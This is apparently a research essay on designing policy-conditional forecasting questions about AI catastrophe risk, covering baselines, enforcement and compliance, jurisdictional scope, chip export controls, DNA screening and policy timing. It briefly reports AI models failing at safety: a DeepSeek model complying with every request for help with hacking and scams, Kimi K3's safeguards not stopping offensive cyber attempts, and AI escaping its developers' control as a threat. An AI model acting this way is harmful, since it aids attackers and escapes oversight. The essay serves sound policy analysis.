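Some surveys define the harm by comparison with another world. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked 44 people working on long-term AI questions how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for a loss caused by "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" and 30% for a loss caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

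The question about research implicitly involves a policy, because respondents have to compare the actual world with one in which humanity did enough research, where "enough" means whatever amount would have prevented the disaster. One respondent may believe that doubling research budgets would be enough and another that only a thousandfold increase would, yet both could answer 20%. A funder therefore cannot learn from this figure what any particular grant would achieve.

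Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett also surveyed researchers in 2021. They counted an existential catastrophe as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This definition is broad, because never building advanced AI counts as doing things differently. It also covers a future in which humanity makes too little use of AI and so falls permanently short of its potential. A reader objected that the remedies for too much AI and too little AI are opposites, and was told in reply that the instructions should have made the combination clear. A ban on frontier AI could lower the risk from too much AI while raising the risk from too little. The breadth matters less for the survey's own purpose, which was to learn which dangers researchers feared, not which policies they favoured.

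Another question in the same survey described a baseline directly. Respondents imagined that AI safety and governance received no further money or work from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality, three overlapping intellectual movements, and that the world was otherwise unchanged in important ways. The question listed changed beliefs about the importance of AI risk as an example of what to exclude, which stops respondents from inferring that the researchers left because AI had turned out to be safe. But the wording leaves unclear whether governments, universities or AI companies would have hired people to fill the gap. A respondent who treats such hiring as an "important change" will exclude it and attribute a larger effect to the missing researchers.

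Little can be inferred from such definitions after the fact, because the surveys differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the wording. Clarke and colleagues included deliberate misuse as well as the unintended AI behaviour that Bensinger's question covered, so their estimates should have been higher, but their median was 10%, against 30% in Bensinger's survey. MIRI staff, who were unusually pessimistic, made up 5 of the 27 people who gave an affiliation in Bensinger's survey and 1 of 43 in the other. The median among Bensinger's respondents with an affiliation other than MIRI was still 26%. Clarke and colleagues also offered a menu of answers with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

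Even to judge whether a catastrophe was "caused by AI", respondents must imagine a world without AI's contribution. In the rapid scenario, the median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. Experts typically attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI in that scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly picture a catastrophe without it, while others saw large risks that had little to do with AI.

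Asking about catastrophes from any cause, with and without the policy, avoids that judgement and also captures the policy's side effects. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 15% consists of 10 points from AI and 5 from everything else. Licensing lowers the AI part to 8 points, but it also delays medical research that would have helped to stop a pandemic, which raises the rest to 6. The total falls by only 1 point, whereas a forecast limited to AI would show a reduction of 2. The drawback is that AI experts would have to forecast pandemics and nuclear wars as well.

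## Enacted, in force, enforced and obeyed

Besides the baseline, a forecaster has to define the world with the policy. In that world, "frontier AI developers must be licensed" could be true from the day the president signs a bill, even though no developer needs a licence yet and some may never apply for one.

### From bill to behaviour

A statute begins as a proposal. It is enacted once the legislature has passed the bill and the head of state has signed it, if a signature is required. It comes into force later, often by a year or more, so that officials have time to write detailed rules. Authorities then enforce it, and the people it covers obey it, each to some degree.

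Treaties have an extra stage, ratification. A government that signs a treaty approves the text, but to be bound by it, the government must usually also ratify it, which means formally consenting to be bound. In the United States, ratification needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. The treaty enters into force once enough countries have ratified it, and the countries it then binds are called its parties.

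A policy can stall at any stage, and countries sometimes comply without completing the earlier stages. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Nearly three decades later, neither had ratified it and it had not entered into force. Yet neither country announced a nuclear test explosion in the 25 years after signing. A forecast made in 1996 would have matched what happened if it had assumed that both countries would stop announcing tests, but not if it had assumed that both would ratify the treaty.

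An invented example shows how much the choice of stage can change a forecast. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% without a licensing law, 3% if developers widely obey one, and still 5% if they ignore it. A forecaster gives a bill a 25% chance of being enacted, an enacted law a 90% chance of coming into force, and a law in force a 60% chance of being seriously enforced. There is a 90% chance that developers would widely obey an enforced law, and a 20% chance that they would widely obey an unenforced one.

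| Condition | Chance that developers widely obey | Risk | Reduction from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legislator introduces the bill | 14% | 4.7% | 0.3 points |
| Congress enacts the law | 56% | 3.9% | 1.1 points |
| The law is in force | 62% | 3.8% | 1.2 points |
| Authorities seriously enforce it | 90% | 3.2% | 1.8 points |
| Developers widely obey it | 100% | 3% | 2 points |

Changing "enacts" to "is in force" hardly changes the risk estimate. Adding enforcement lowers it by nearly 0.6 points more. Legal force is easier to check than enforcement. Anyone can look up whether a statute has taken effect, but "seriously enforce" needs a definition, perhaps a minimum number of inspections a year, and the evidence of whether developers obey may be on their own servers. A designer who wants a condition that can be verified will be tempted to stop at legal force and leave out enforcement, which has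 the larger effect on the estimate.

### Two questions about a US-China treaty

Two Metaculus questions differ mainly in the stage of a treaty they ask about. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks whether the US and China will sign such a treaty before a given year. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) asks whether both countries will join one. The table compares the forecasts from late 2024 with those from 2025 or later in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*.

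| Year | Signed, late 2024 | Party, late 2024 | Signed, later | Party, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 35% | 20% | 26% | 16% |
| 2035 | 58% | 30% | 40% | 25% |

For 2040, the forecasts in late 2024 were 70% on Metaculus for signing and 37% on Metaculus for membership.

The gap is in the expected direction, since signing is easier than ratifying. If a single consistent person held the 2024 views, and both countries had to sign a treaty before joining it, that person would give a treaty signed before 2030 about a 57% chance of having both countries as parties by then (20% divided by 35%). A treaty that lowers the risk by 2 points once both countries are parties, and does nothing before, would then lower it by only about 1.1 points in a forecast whose condition was "signed".

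Slow ratification doesn't explain the gap well. If ratification were just delayed by a few years, the share of signed treaties that both countries had joined should rise over time, because more of those treaties would be old. But the implied share falls from 57% for 2030 to 52% for 2035 and 53% for 2040. Forecasters would have to believe that the two countries are quite likely to sign a treaty and never ratify it, which is believable given the test-ban treaty.

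But the two forecasts probably do not reflect one set of beliefs. Only 19 Metaculus forecasters had answered the "signed" question in late 2024. By the time the later figures appeared, 26 had answered it and 22 had answered the "party" question, and these were not necessarily the same people. Over the same period, the forecast for a signature before 2040 fell from about 70% to 50%, although the question's title did not change. That 20-point fall is larger than the 15-point gap between the two questions for 2030. New forecasters, changes of mind and political news can evidently move these forecasts as much as the difference between signing and joining does.

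The titles also differ in ways unrelated to ratification. "Before 2030" excludes a treaty signed in March 2030, but "party in 2030" could include one that both countries joined that month. A treaty that the US signed in 2027 and renounced in 2029 would count as signed, though the US would not be a party in 2030. To isolate the effect of the stage, someone would have to ask the same people both questions on the same day, with the same deadline.

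A forecaster who knows that both countries are parties to a treaty still knows little about what they do. A treaty described as "monitoring" AI development might require only that they exchange reports. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a much stronger agreement, in which a coalition led by the US and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. They make verification a key part of it because the parties don't trust each other. Two forecasters could both assume that the US and China are parties to an AI treaty, with one picturing this agreement and the other an exchange of reports.

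### Safeguards in practice and safeguards in law

The biorisk study by Williams and colleagues contains the same ambiguity within a single condition, the one under which the median expert's estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. The panel answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. Respondents also considered a milder scenario in which 10% of non-experts, instead of half, could synthesise influenza virus, and the safeguards again brought the estimated risk close to its unconditional level.

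Williams and colleagues describe these safeguards in two ways in the memo that summarises their study. In the key findings, AI companies implement measures against jailbreaks, and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Later in the memo, major economies require the screening and frontier developers must keep their models' weights private, but Williams and colleagues don't specify who institutes the safeguards against jailbreaks. Only this second description includes the obligation to keep weights private, which could matter a great deal because anyone who can download a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. The study's abstract has a third version, "the adoption of LLM safeguards and mandatory nucleic acid screening".

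An AI company that implements a safeguard has complied, even though the safeguard might still fail, but a company that is legally required to screen orders might not screen them. A respondent therefore has to assume compliance for the AI half of the condition and forecast it for the screening half. The second description changes part of the AI half from something companies do to something the law requires.

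Invented numbers show why this affects the interpretation of the 0.4%. One expert believes that the safeguards leave a risk of 0.4% when everybody follows them. Another puts that figure at 0.3%, but sees a 20% chance that companies largely ignore the law, in which case the risk would be 0.8%. The second expert's answer is

0.8 × 0.3% + 0.2 × 0.8% = 0.4%

The two experts give the same answer, but the second thinks better enforcement could remove a quarter of the remaining risk, while the first thinks it would remove none. TIME reported that the safeguards could reduce the risk to 0.4% "if implemented", which fits only the first expert's view.

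The history of DNA screening gives respondents reason to doubt that everyone would comply. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* reports that screening remained largely voluntary for decades, with no binding enforcement mechanism. In 2024 the White House science office adopted a framework under which institutions with federal research funding would have to buy only from companies that screened. The first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025 and a stricter one on 13 October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

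The experts in the biorisk study answered after the government had adopted this framework but before its first stage was due to begin. Experts who agreed about the biology could therefore have disagreed about how much a new legal requirement would add. An expert who expected the framework to be working in 2028 would already have included some screening in the 1.25%, and so would have attributed less to the new law than an expert who expected the framework to collapse.

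Forecasters can disagree widely even when a question mentions no policy. In a later survey of 77 forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a similar outbreak in 2028 without specifying any safeguards. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Assumptions about compliance with a new law can't explain that spread. They matter more for the difference between a respondent's answers with and without the policy, which is what a legislator would want to use.

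### New York's law on hiring software

Few AI laws are old enough for anyone to compare their text with what happened. One exception is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. The city enacted it in 2021 and it took effect in 2023, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Employers must hire an independent auditor every year to test the software for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such software. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

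In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the AI hiring law in its first two years. The auditors judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints from the public, but when the auditors tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. City officials had found one problem when they reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

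For a policy-conditional question, the two counts are more useful than the verdict. A survey could have stipulated "and officials check that employers comply", and the condition would have been true, because officials did check 32 companies, though they found very little. A condition about enforcement has to specify how thorough the checks are, for example by requiring that inspectors see the software in use. The department has since agreed to do that where appropriate, and has accepted most of the Comptroller's other recommendations.

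Neither count gives a compliance rate. The 17 problems could include several at one company, and the auditors called them only potential problems. The 32 companies had all published something, so the sample left out every employer that ignored the law completely. Outsiders can't get the rate by counting the employers that published nothing either, because some may be breaking the law while others may have concluded that it doesn't cover them. Wright, Muenster and colleagues named this problem in the title of their 2024 study of the law, *Null Compliance*.

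Employers can easily reach that conclusion because, under the city's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies solely on the software's output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that gives a recruiter's opinion the same weight as the software's score could fall outside the law without changing the software. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave much to the auditors, including how they get access to the algorithm and what evidence they collect.

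Full compliance might not reduce bias much either. The law requires employers to test, publish and notify, but not to stop using software that fails the test. A forecaster told to assume that everyone obeys the law would still have to judge whether publicity and the fear of lawsuits change what employers do. A licensing law for frontier AI could have the same weakness if developers had to file a safety plan but nobody had the power to refuse them a licence.

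New York's record doesn't apply directly to frontier AI. A city department has to monitor a great many employers, while a licensing office would monitor a few well-known companies. Those companies may also be more afraid of the government. Anthropic, for example, disabled two models for every customer, which was more than the June 2026 directive required. But a frontier developer that breaks a rule may gain a lead worth billions of dollars, far more than an employer saves by skipping a bias audit.

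### What European experts would pay for

Experts on European AI policy seem to have drawn a similar lesson from earlier laws. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method meant to bring out disagreements about policy rather than produce consensus. In two rounds in mid-2024, 29 policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and people from industry answered questions about the future of the EU's AI Act.

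Eighteen of the respondents rated, from 1 to 5, how important six factors were for keeping the Act effective as AI changes. Enough resources for the authorities that enforce it averaged 4.4, and 67% gave it the top mark. The power to update the Act through secondary legislation averaged 3.9. A definition of AI that isn't tied to a particular technology and the Act's approach of regulating uses according to their risk both averaged 3.6. Much of the public argument about the Act had been about these last two factors.

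The result is less striking than the ranking suggests, because the item referred to "sufficient" resources, which few people would call unimportant. The experts were also judging how well the Act would age, not how much it would reduce harm. Only two of the 22 respondents in the first round worked in industry, and one of 19 in the second. Ojanen and colleagues doubt that this affected the finding on enforcement, since companies also want legal certainty, but a company that hoped for lenient inspectors might have answered differently.

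The panel agreed much less on whether strong enforcement would happen. Most respondents wanted the European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the Act, to become a powerful enforcement agency, but they had no strong consensus on whether it would. Several criticised the weak enforcement of the EU's data protection law. If a survey asked these experts for the risk "with the AI Act in force", their answers would depend on how strongly each expected the Act to be enforced, and they considered enforcement the most important factor.

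### Who disobeys

When respondents do forecast compliance, a single percentage isn't enough. Suppose ten developers together create a 5% risk of catastrophe, and a rule cuts the contribution of any developer that obeys it by 40%. If all ten obey, the risk falls to 3%. If only five obey, the reduction depends on how much of the risk those five contribute.

Reduction = 40% × share of the risk that comes from developers who obey

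| Who breaks the rule | Share of the risk from those who obey | Reduction | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five typical developers | 50% | 20% | 4% |
| The five riskiest | 10% | 4% | 4.8% |
| The five safest | 90% | 36% | 3.2% |

Compliance is 50% in every row, but the rule does nine times as much good in the last row as in the one above it. Forecasters therefore can't directly use a headline figure such as "half of developers comply".

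The middle row is a reasonable fear because a careful developer already does much of what a safety rule requires and has little to change, while a reckless one would have to change the most. The last row is also plausible if the riskiest developers are the largest. Large companies attract inspectors and have more to lose, so the violators might mostly be small firms with weak models. Which row applies depends partly on enforcement, because even an office with ten inspectors can watch the five riskiest developers if it knows who they are.

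Disobedience can also make the violators more dangerous. If the rule slows down the developers who obey it, customers and staff may move to those who don't. Suppose this raises the contribution of five typical violators by a quarter, from 2.5 to 3.1 points, while the other five developers still cut theirs from 2.5 to 1.5. The remaining risk is then 4.6%, so the rule has reduced risk by about 8% instead of 20%.

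All of this assumes that the risks from different developers add up. The risks from different DNA providers don't, because an attacker needs only one careless provider. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates that roughly 80% of commercial providers would have to screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. According to IFP, tests in which researchers posed as attackers have shown that a determined buyer can currently get dangerous sequences from providers that screen badly or not at all.

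IFP also argues that screening can work well with less than full coverage if attackers can't tell who screens. Simplified arithmetic supports this, assuming that a provider that screens always catches a dangerous order. An attacker who knows which providers don't screen will order from them, so even 80% coverage stops nothing. If the attacker has to guess, and needs orders from three different providers, the chance of avoiding all the screeners is about 0.5³ = 12.5% when half of the providers screen and 0.2³ = 0.8% when 80% do. How well a law works therefore depends on what attackers know as well as on the compliance rate.

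For the biorisk condition, then, a respondent who expects 60% of providers to obey a screening law shouldn't simply count 60% of its benefit. The same could be true of a frontier AI rule if the danger is misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon can use whichever sufficiently capable model has the weakest safeguards, so one violator may undo much of what the others achieve.

### Whether to assume full compliance

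A survey designer can avoid most of these difficulties by telling respondents to assume that everyone obeys. Government analysts often make the same assumption. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, generally assumes full compliance when it estimates the costs and benefits of a rule. This makes estimates for different rules comparable and prevents analysts from counting the same benefit twice, first for the rule and then for a later campaign to enforce it.

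Assuming compliance also helps in a survey on AI risk, because experts on AI may know little about how inspectorates work and would otherwise have to guess. Disagreement among their answers then has more to do with the policy itself. The resulting forecast also gives an upper limit on what stricter enforcement could achieve, just as a forecast that assumes thorough testing of every model gives an upper limit on what a testing law could achieve through testing.

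The main objection is that compliance depends on the law. Strict rules are more expensive to obey, so more companies may break them, and a survey that assumes full compliance favours the strictest proposal. Suppose a strict law would cut the risk by 40% if everyone obeyed and a modest one by 20%, and that violators are typical developers. If 30% obey the strict law and 90% obey the modest one, the actual reductions are

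Strict law: 0.3 × 40% = 12%

Modest law: 0.9 × 20% = 18%

A legislator who read only the full-compliance forecasts would choose the wrong law. An environmental agency can partly guard against this mistake by checking its compliance assumption against decades of inspection records, but no such records exist for frontier AI.

For some policies, assuming compliance also comes close to assuming the answer. If the condition is that every developer in the world obeys a ban on building dangerous AI, little is left to forecast except accidents and mistakes about what counts as dangerous. Most of the dispute over such a ban is about whether anyone could enforce it, and a survey question with this condition would exclude that dispute. Some respondents who found the instruction absurd would also ignore it and lower their estimate of the ban's benefit to allow for noncompliance, without saying so.

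A better default for most surveys is to specify enforcement and let respondents forecast compliance. The condition might read, "From 1 January 2030 a US licensing office with 200 technical inspectors has access to developers' computing records and can halt any training run within a day." An official drafting a bill can provide for inspectors and legal powers but can't guarantee that developers will comply. Respondents still have to judge whether developers would hide their training runs, which is a question about AI that AI experts can help answer.

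If a survey has room for another question, respondents can also estimate the risk under full compliance. If a respondent estimates the risk at 5% without the law, 4% with the law and the office as described, and 3% if every developer obeys, then the law as drafted reduces the risk by 1 percentage point in that respondent's view, and stricter enforcement could reduce it by at most about 1 more. If another respondent answers 5%, 3.1% and 3%, the two agree on how much the law would reduce the risk if every developer obeyed it, but disagree on how much of that reduction the inspectors would achieve.

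## Which countries and developers the policy covers

A US licensing office could halt an AI training run in Texas but not one in Beijing. Forecasters who agree on how well the office would work may therefore still disagree about how much of the world's AI risk its licensing law would affect. That depends on which countries, organisations and AI systems the law covers.

### Where a law draws its lines

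A US licensing law could cover companies headquartered in the United States, training runs on US soil, or any model that Americans can use. If a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia and someone in Ohio downloads it, only the third kind of law would cover the model.

A US chip export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts access to computing power according to where a company is headquartered. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than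 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly the capacity of 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

A licensing law also has to distinguish frontier developers from everyone else. Computing power is a convenient test because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but better algorithms can produce an equally dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold. The draft treaty in Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) therefore restricts research as well as training. It would also monitor medium-sized training runs.

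A capability test measures the danger more directly, but someone has to decide what counts as passing. In July 2026, British and American government testers tested whether Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out a simulated attack on a corporate network. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. A law covering models "able to complete" such an attack would need to specify whether one success is enough.

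Legislators can also base a law's requirements on the size of the company. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would set a developer's duties according to its size. California's frontier AI law, as enacted in 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its strictest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

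Another choice is whether the policy covers only the release of models or also their use inside the company. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A condition based on that requirement alone would leave out a model that a company uses only internally, perhaps to write the code for the model's successor. This omission would matter little to a forecaster who worries mainly about misuse by the public. But one who worries about AI escaping its developers' control might think the law misses most of the danger, or even adds to it if companies respond by using powerful models in private for longer.

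### When activity moves

A restriction in one country can push risky activity into others. Suppose a policy covers 70% of the world's risky AI activity and halves the risk from it. The remaining risk, as a share of the original total, is

30% + 0.5 × 70% = 65%

Now suppose a quarter of the covered activity, or 17.5% of the world total, moves abroad, where it is as dangerous as it was before the policy. The policy then covers only 52.5%, and the remaining risk is

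30% + 17.5% + 0.5 × 52.5% = 73.75%

The policy still helps, but the reduction shrinks from 35% to 26.25%. The result changes much more if the activity becomes more dangerous when it moves, or if developers outside the policy's scope copy its safeguards.

| What happens outside the policy's scope | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing moves | 65% |
| A quarter of covered activity moves, and is as dangerous as before | 73.75% |
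| A quarter moves, and becomes twice as dangerous | 91.25% |
| A quarter moves, and becomes three times as dangerous | 108.75% |
| A quarter moves, but all activity outside the scope becomes a fifth less dangerous | 64.25% |

In this example, the policy does more harm than good if moving makes the activity more than 2.5 times as dangerous. The last row is slightly better than the first, so even modest imitation abroad can make up for a substantial loss of activity. Forecasters who agree on all of the policy's domestic effects could still disagree about whether it raises or lowers the total risk.

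Activity can move abroad without any company relocating, because customers can switch to a foreign developer just as they can to a domestic one that breaks the rules. A worldwide policy avoids this problem, which is one reason Scher wants a global treaty. Another reason is that a superintelligence built in any country would threaten people in all of them.

### Chinese models in late 2026

The argument that restrictions favour less careful actors holds only if developers elsewhere are capable and careless. Chinese developers are certainly capable. Many of them publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a public proprietary model first reached the scores of the best open-weight ones. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro,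 was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

A US law against publishing the weights of frontier models would leave the world's best open-weight model available unless China adopted a similar law. A respondent who takes "frontier AI developers may not publish weights" to mean only American developers will expect the policy to have a much smaller effect than one who also includes Chinese developers such as Moonshot.

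The lag on a general index may understate the gap in dangerous abilities. In the July tests, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. On another test, it never gained full control of the targeted software in 41 tasks, while the best US models did so in 20 on average. However, the version tested was earlier than the one Raschka ranked first, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that defenders have only "a short window to prepare".

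There is also evidence of carelessness. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. An article in Just Security describes a DeepSeek model that complied with every request from US government testers for help with hacking and online scams. The July tests don't show how much safer the US models are, because the testers wanted to measure those models' full capabilities and switched off safeguards that are on in the public versions.

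Moonshot was more cautious with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyber-related data from the model's training, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), and said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. Removing the data is probably harder for users to reverse than training a model to refuse.

Moonshot's decision is consistent with the view that leading countries set norms and caution spreads, but it is weak evidence that American rules caused the change. China had proposed its own export controls on AI hacking tools a week earlier, and Moonshot may have been responding to those, or to the same attacks that worried everyone else. A forecaster who expects Chinese developers to become more careful anyway should include that improvement in both the baseline and the forecast with a US law.

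The lag suggests how much a US-only law could do about misuse. If American companies must block a certain kind of attack and a Chinese model without such safeguards catches up three months later, the law gives defenders about three months to fix the weaknesses that the attack exploits. The extra time could be valuable, but a respondent who assumes that the safeguards work until 2050 will report a much larger effect. If the law instead stops American developers from training better models for more than three months, a Chinese developer could take the lead, though perhaps more slowly if it had been learning from American models.

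### Control over chips and markets

A country that leads in AI can also influence developers it doesn't regulate by controlling the chips they need. In a piece published by the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, David Feith cites estimates that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Scher estimates that about three factories make the main processors for all the world's AI chips, and argues that inspectors could track everything that leaves them. On this view, the part of the 70% that tried to move abroad would struggle to find chips.

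US export controls have tested this argument since 2022, and many chips have still reached China. Juniewicz (2026), in *Diversion and resale*, estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and press reports about chips that left legal supply chains, and adjusts for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities detect.

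Later evidence also points to large-scale smuggling. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in connection with 130 advanced AI servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

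The smuggled chips made up a third of China's computing power but only about 3% of the world's, and Chinese companies might have bought far more without the controls, so the smuggling doesn't show that the controls failed. A forecaster judging a US licensing law needs to know how much computing power would be available to developers outside its scope, and smuggling makes that amount larger than it would be if everyone followed the export rules.

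Besides smuggling chips, Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal. Juniewicz's estimate leaves out these rented chips. The November rule restricts such rentals. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion higher. US companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from the licence requirement. A forecast made in October about the effect of "US chip export controls" would therefore have been about a narrower policy than the one in force by December. Whoever writes the question can avoid this by naming the rule and its date or by asking respondents to allow for future extensions.

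### A threshold for DNA screening

Each extra country does not necessarily add the same benefit. Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) estimates this effect for DNA synthesis providers that screen orders. In its model, an attacker may be deterred, find a provider that doesn't screen, or try again after a refusal. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% of providers adds almost no benefit, because an attacker can still easily find one that doesn't screen. The benefit grows faster once coverage passes 50% to 60%, and the institute sets a target of 80%. It also wants 90% of providers to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests.

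With a curve like this, it matters a great deal which economies count as "major" in the biorisk study's condition that "major economies" require screening. The United States has 25% of the providers that make gene-length DNA, China has 33% and the European Union has 11%. This example assumes that every provider under a mandate complies and that a third of the others screen voluntarily.

| Reading of "major economies" | Providers under a mandate | Total that screen |
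|---|---|---|
| The US | 25% | 50% |
| The US and the EU | 36% | 57% |
| The US, the EU and China | 69% | 79% |

An expert who includes China would expect coverage close to the target, while one who leaves it out would expect coverage near the point where the gains start to speed up. The two experts could give very different forecasts even if they agreed about the biology and the institute's model.

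The threshold is an estimate. Nobody can check the model against real attacks, because there is no known case of anyone building a bioweapon from synthetic DNA. The institute also campaigns for mandatory screening. It supports its case for partial coverage with LoJack, a hidden tracking device that sharply reduced car theft in American cities even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. That comparison does not fit well with the model, in which 20% coverage has almost no effect. The difference may be that LoJack led police to the thief, whereas a DNA buyer turned away by one provider can try another, unless the first provider reports the order.

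National rules can also affect more providers than the table suggests. The Institute for Progress spoke to a German provider that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal research grants. A US rule therefore influenced a provider in Germany through its customers, although one example is little evidence of how often this happens.

### The criteria of a moratorium market

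Some forecasting questions do define the coalition. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a market called *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most things humans can. The market resolves "yes" if a binding or enforced moratorium on frontier AI begins before 2034. The moratorium must limit AI systems by a measure such as computing power or capability, and have real enforcement, such as inspections or chip controls. A ban on autonomous weapons alone doesn't count. In March 2026, nine traders put the chance at 23%.

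The moratorium can satisfy the market's rules on countries in two ways. Under Option A, all major technological powers adopt it, including the United States, China, the EU and the UK. Under Option B, only some of them do, but they commit to enforcing it against everyone else through measures such as sanctions and export controls. They must also credibly threaten to escalate, possibly to cyber or military action.

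These rules are much clearer than "a binding international AI treaty", but they still leave gaps. "All major technological powers" might include Japan or India. An agreement between only the United States and China would fail Option A, and would satisfy Option B only if they threatened the other countries. Yet respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations survey most often chose an agreement between those two as the route to a binding framework. A US-China agreement that included a moratorium would probably cover most frontier development, but the market could still resolve "no".

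The market covers only the probability of a moratorium. If a survey used the same criteria to define the condition in a question about risk, the two options could change the risk in opposite directions. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe from AI or war is 6% with no moratorium, 2% under Option A, and 8% under an Option B coalition that excludes China and threatens to attack its data centres. A respondent who thinks there is an 80% chance that a moratorium would take the form of Option A would answer 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 8% = 3.2%. One who puts that chance at 20% would answer 6.8%. The first would appear to believe that a moratorium nearly halves the risk and the second that it raises the risk, although they agree on the risk under each option.

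Asking about each option separately would reveal that agreement. A survey could also ask respondents about the same law twice, once assuming that only the United States adopts it and once assuming that China does too. If a respondent puts the risk at 4% under the US law and 2.5% under the joint one, they expect China's participation to lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points. That estimate would help an American negotiator decide how much to offer for China's participation.

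## When the policy starts, how long it lasts and when harm is counted

Even if both the United States and China adopt a law, it can reduce risk only while it applies, and the licensing question doesn't specify when that is.

### Four dates

Four dates affect the answer to a question about risk under a policy: the day a legislature adopts the policy, the day somebody first has to obey it, the day it ends, and the last day on which harm counts. A policy can end because a later government abolishes it or because the law contains an expiry date.

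Questions often give only one date, and it can be unclear what that date refers to. In "What is the probability of an AI catastrophe if governments license frontier developers by 2030?", "by 2030" could be the deadline for the licences or for the catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 0.2% a year without licensing and 0.1% a year with it. One respondent counts catastrophes from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, assumes that licensing starts at the beginning of 2028, and answers 0.5%. Another counts from the start of 2027 to the end of 2050, assumes that licensing starts at the beginning of 2030, and answers 2.7%. The second answer is more than five times the first, although both respondents assume the same annual risks.

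A clearer version would read: "Congress passes a licensing law on 1 July 2027. It takes effect on 1 January 2029 and stays in force, unchanged, until the end of 2050. What is the probability that AI kills more than 10% of people between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2050?"

### The same law in different years

The annual hazard is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. With a constant hazard of 0.2% for the 24 years from 2027 to 2050, the total risk is

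1 − 0.998^24 = 4.7%

The LEAP panel's median forecasts for rapid AI progress imply roughly the same hazard. If a law halves the hazard from 2028 onward, the total risk is

1 − 0.998 × 0.999^23 = 2.5%

If the law halves it only from 2032 to 2036, the total is

1 − 0.998^19 × 0.999^5 = 4.2%

The law is equally effective in every year it applies, but it cuts total risk by 47% in one case and by 10% in the other.

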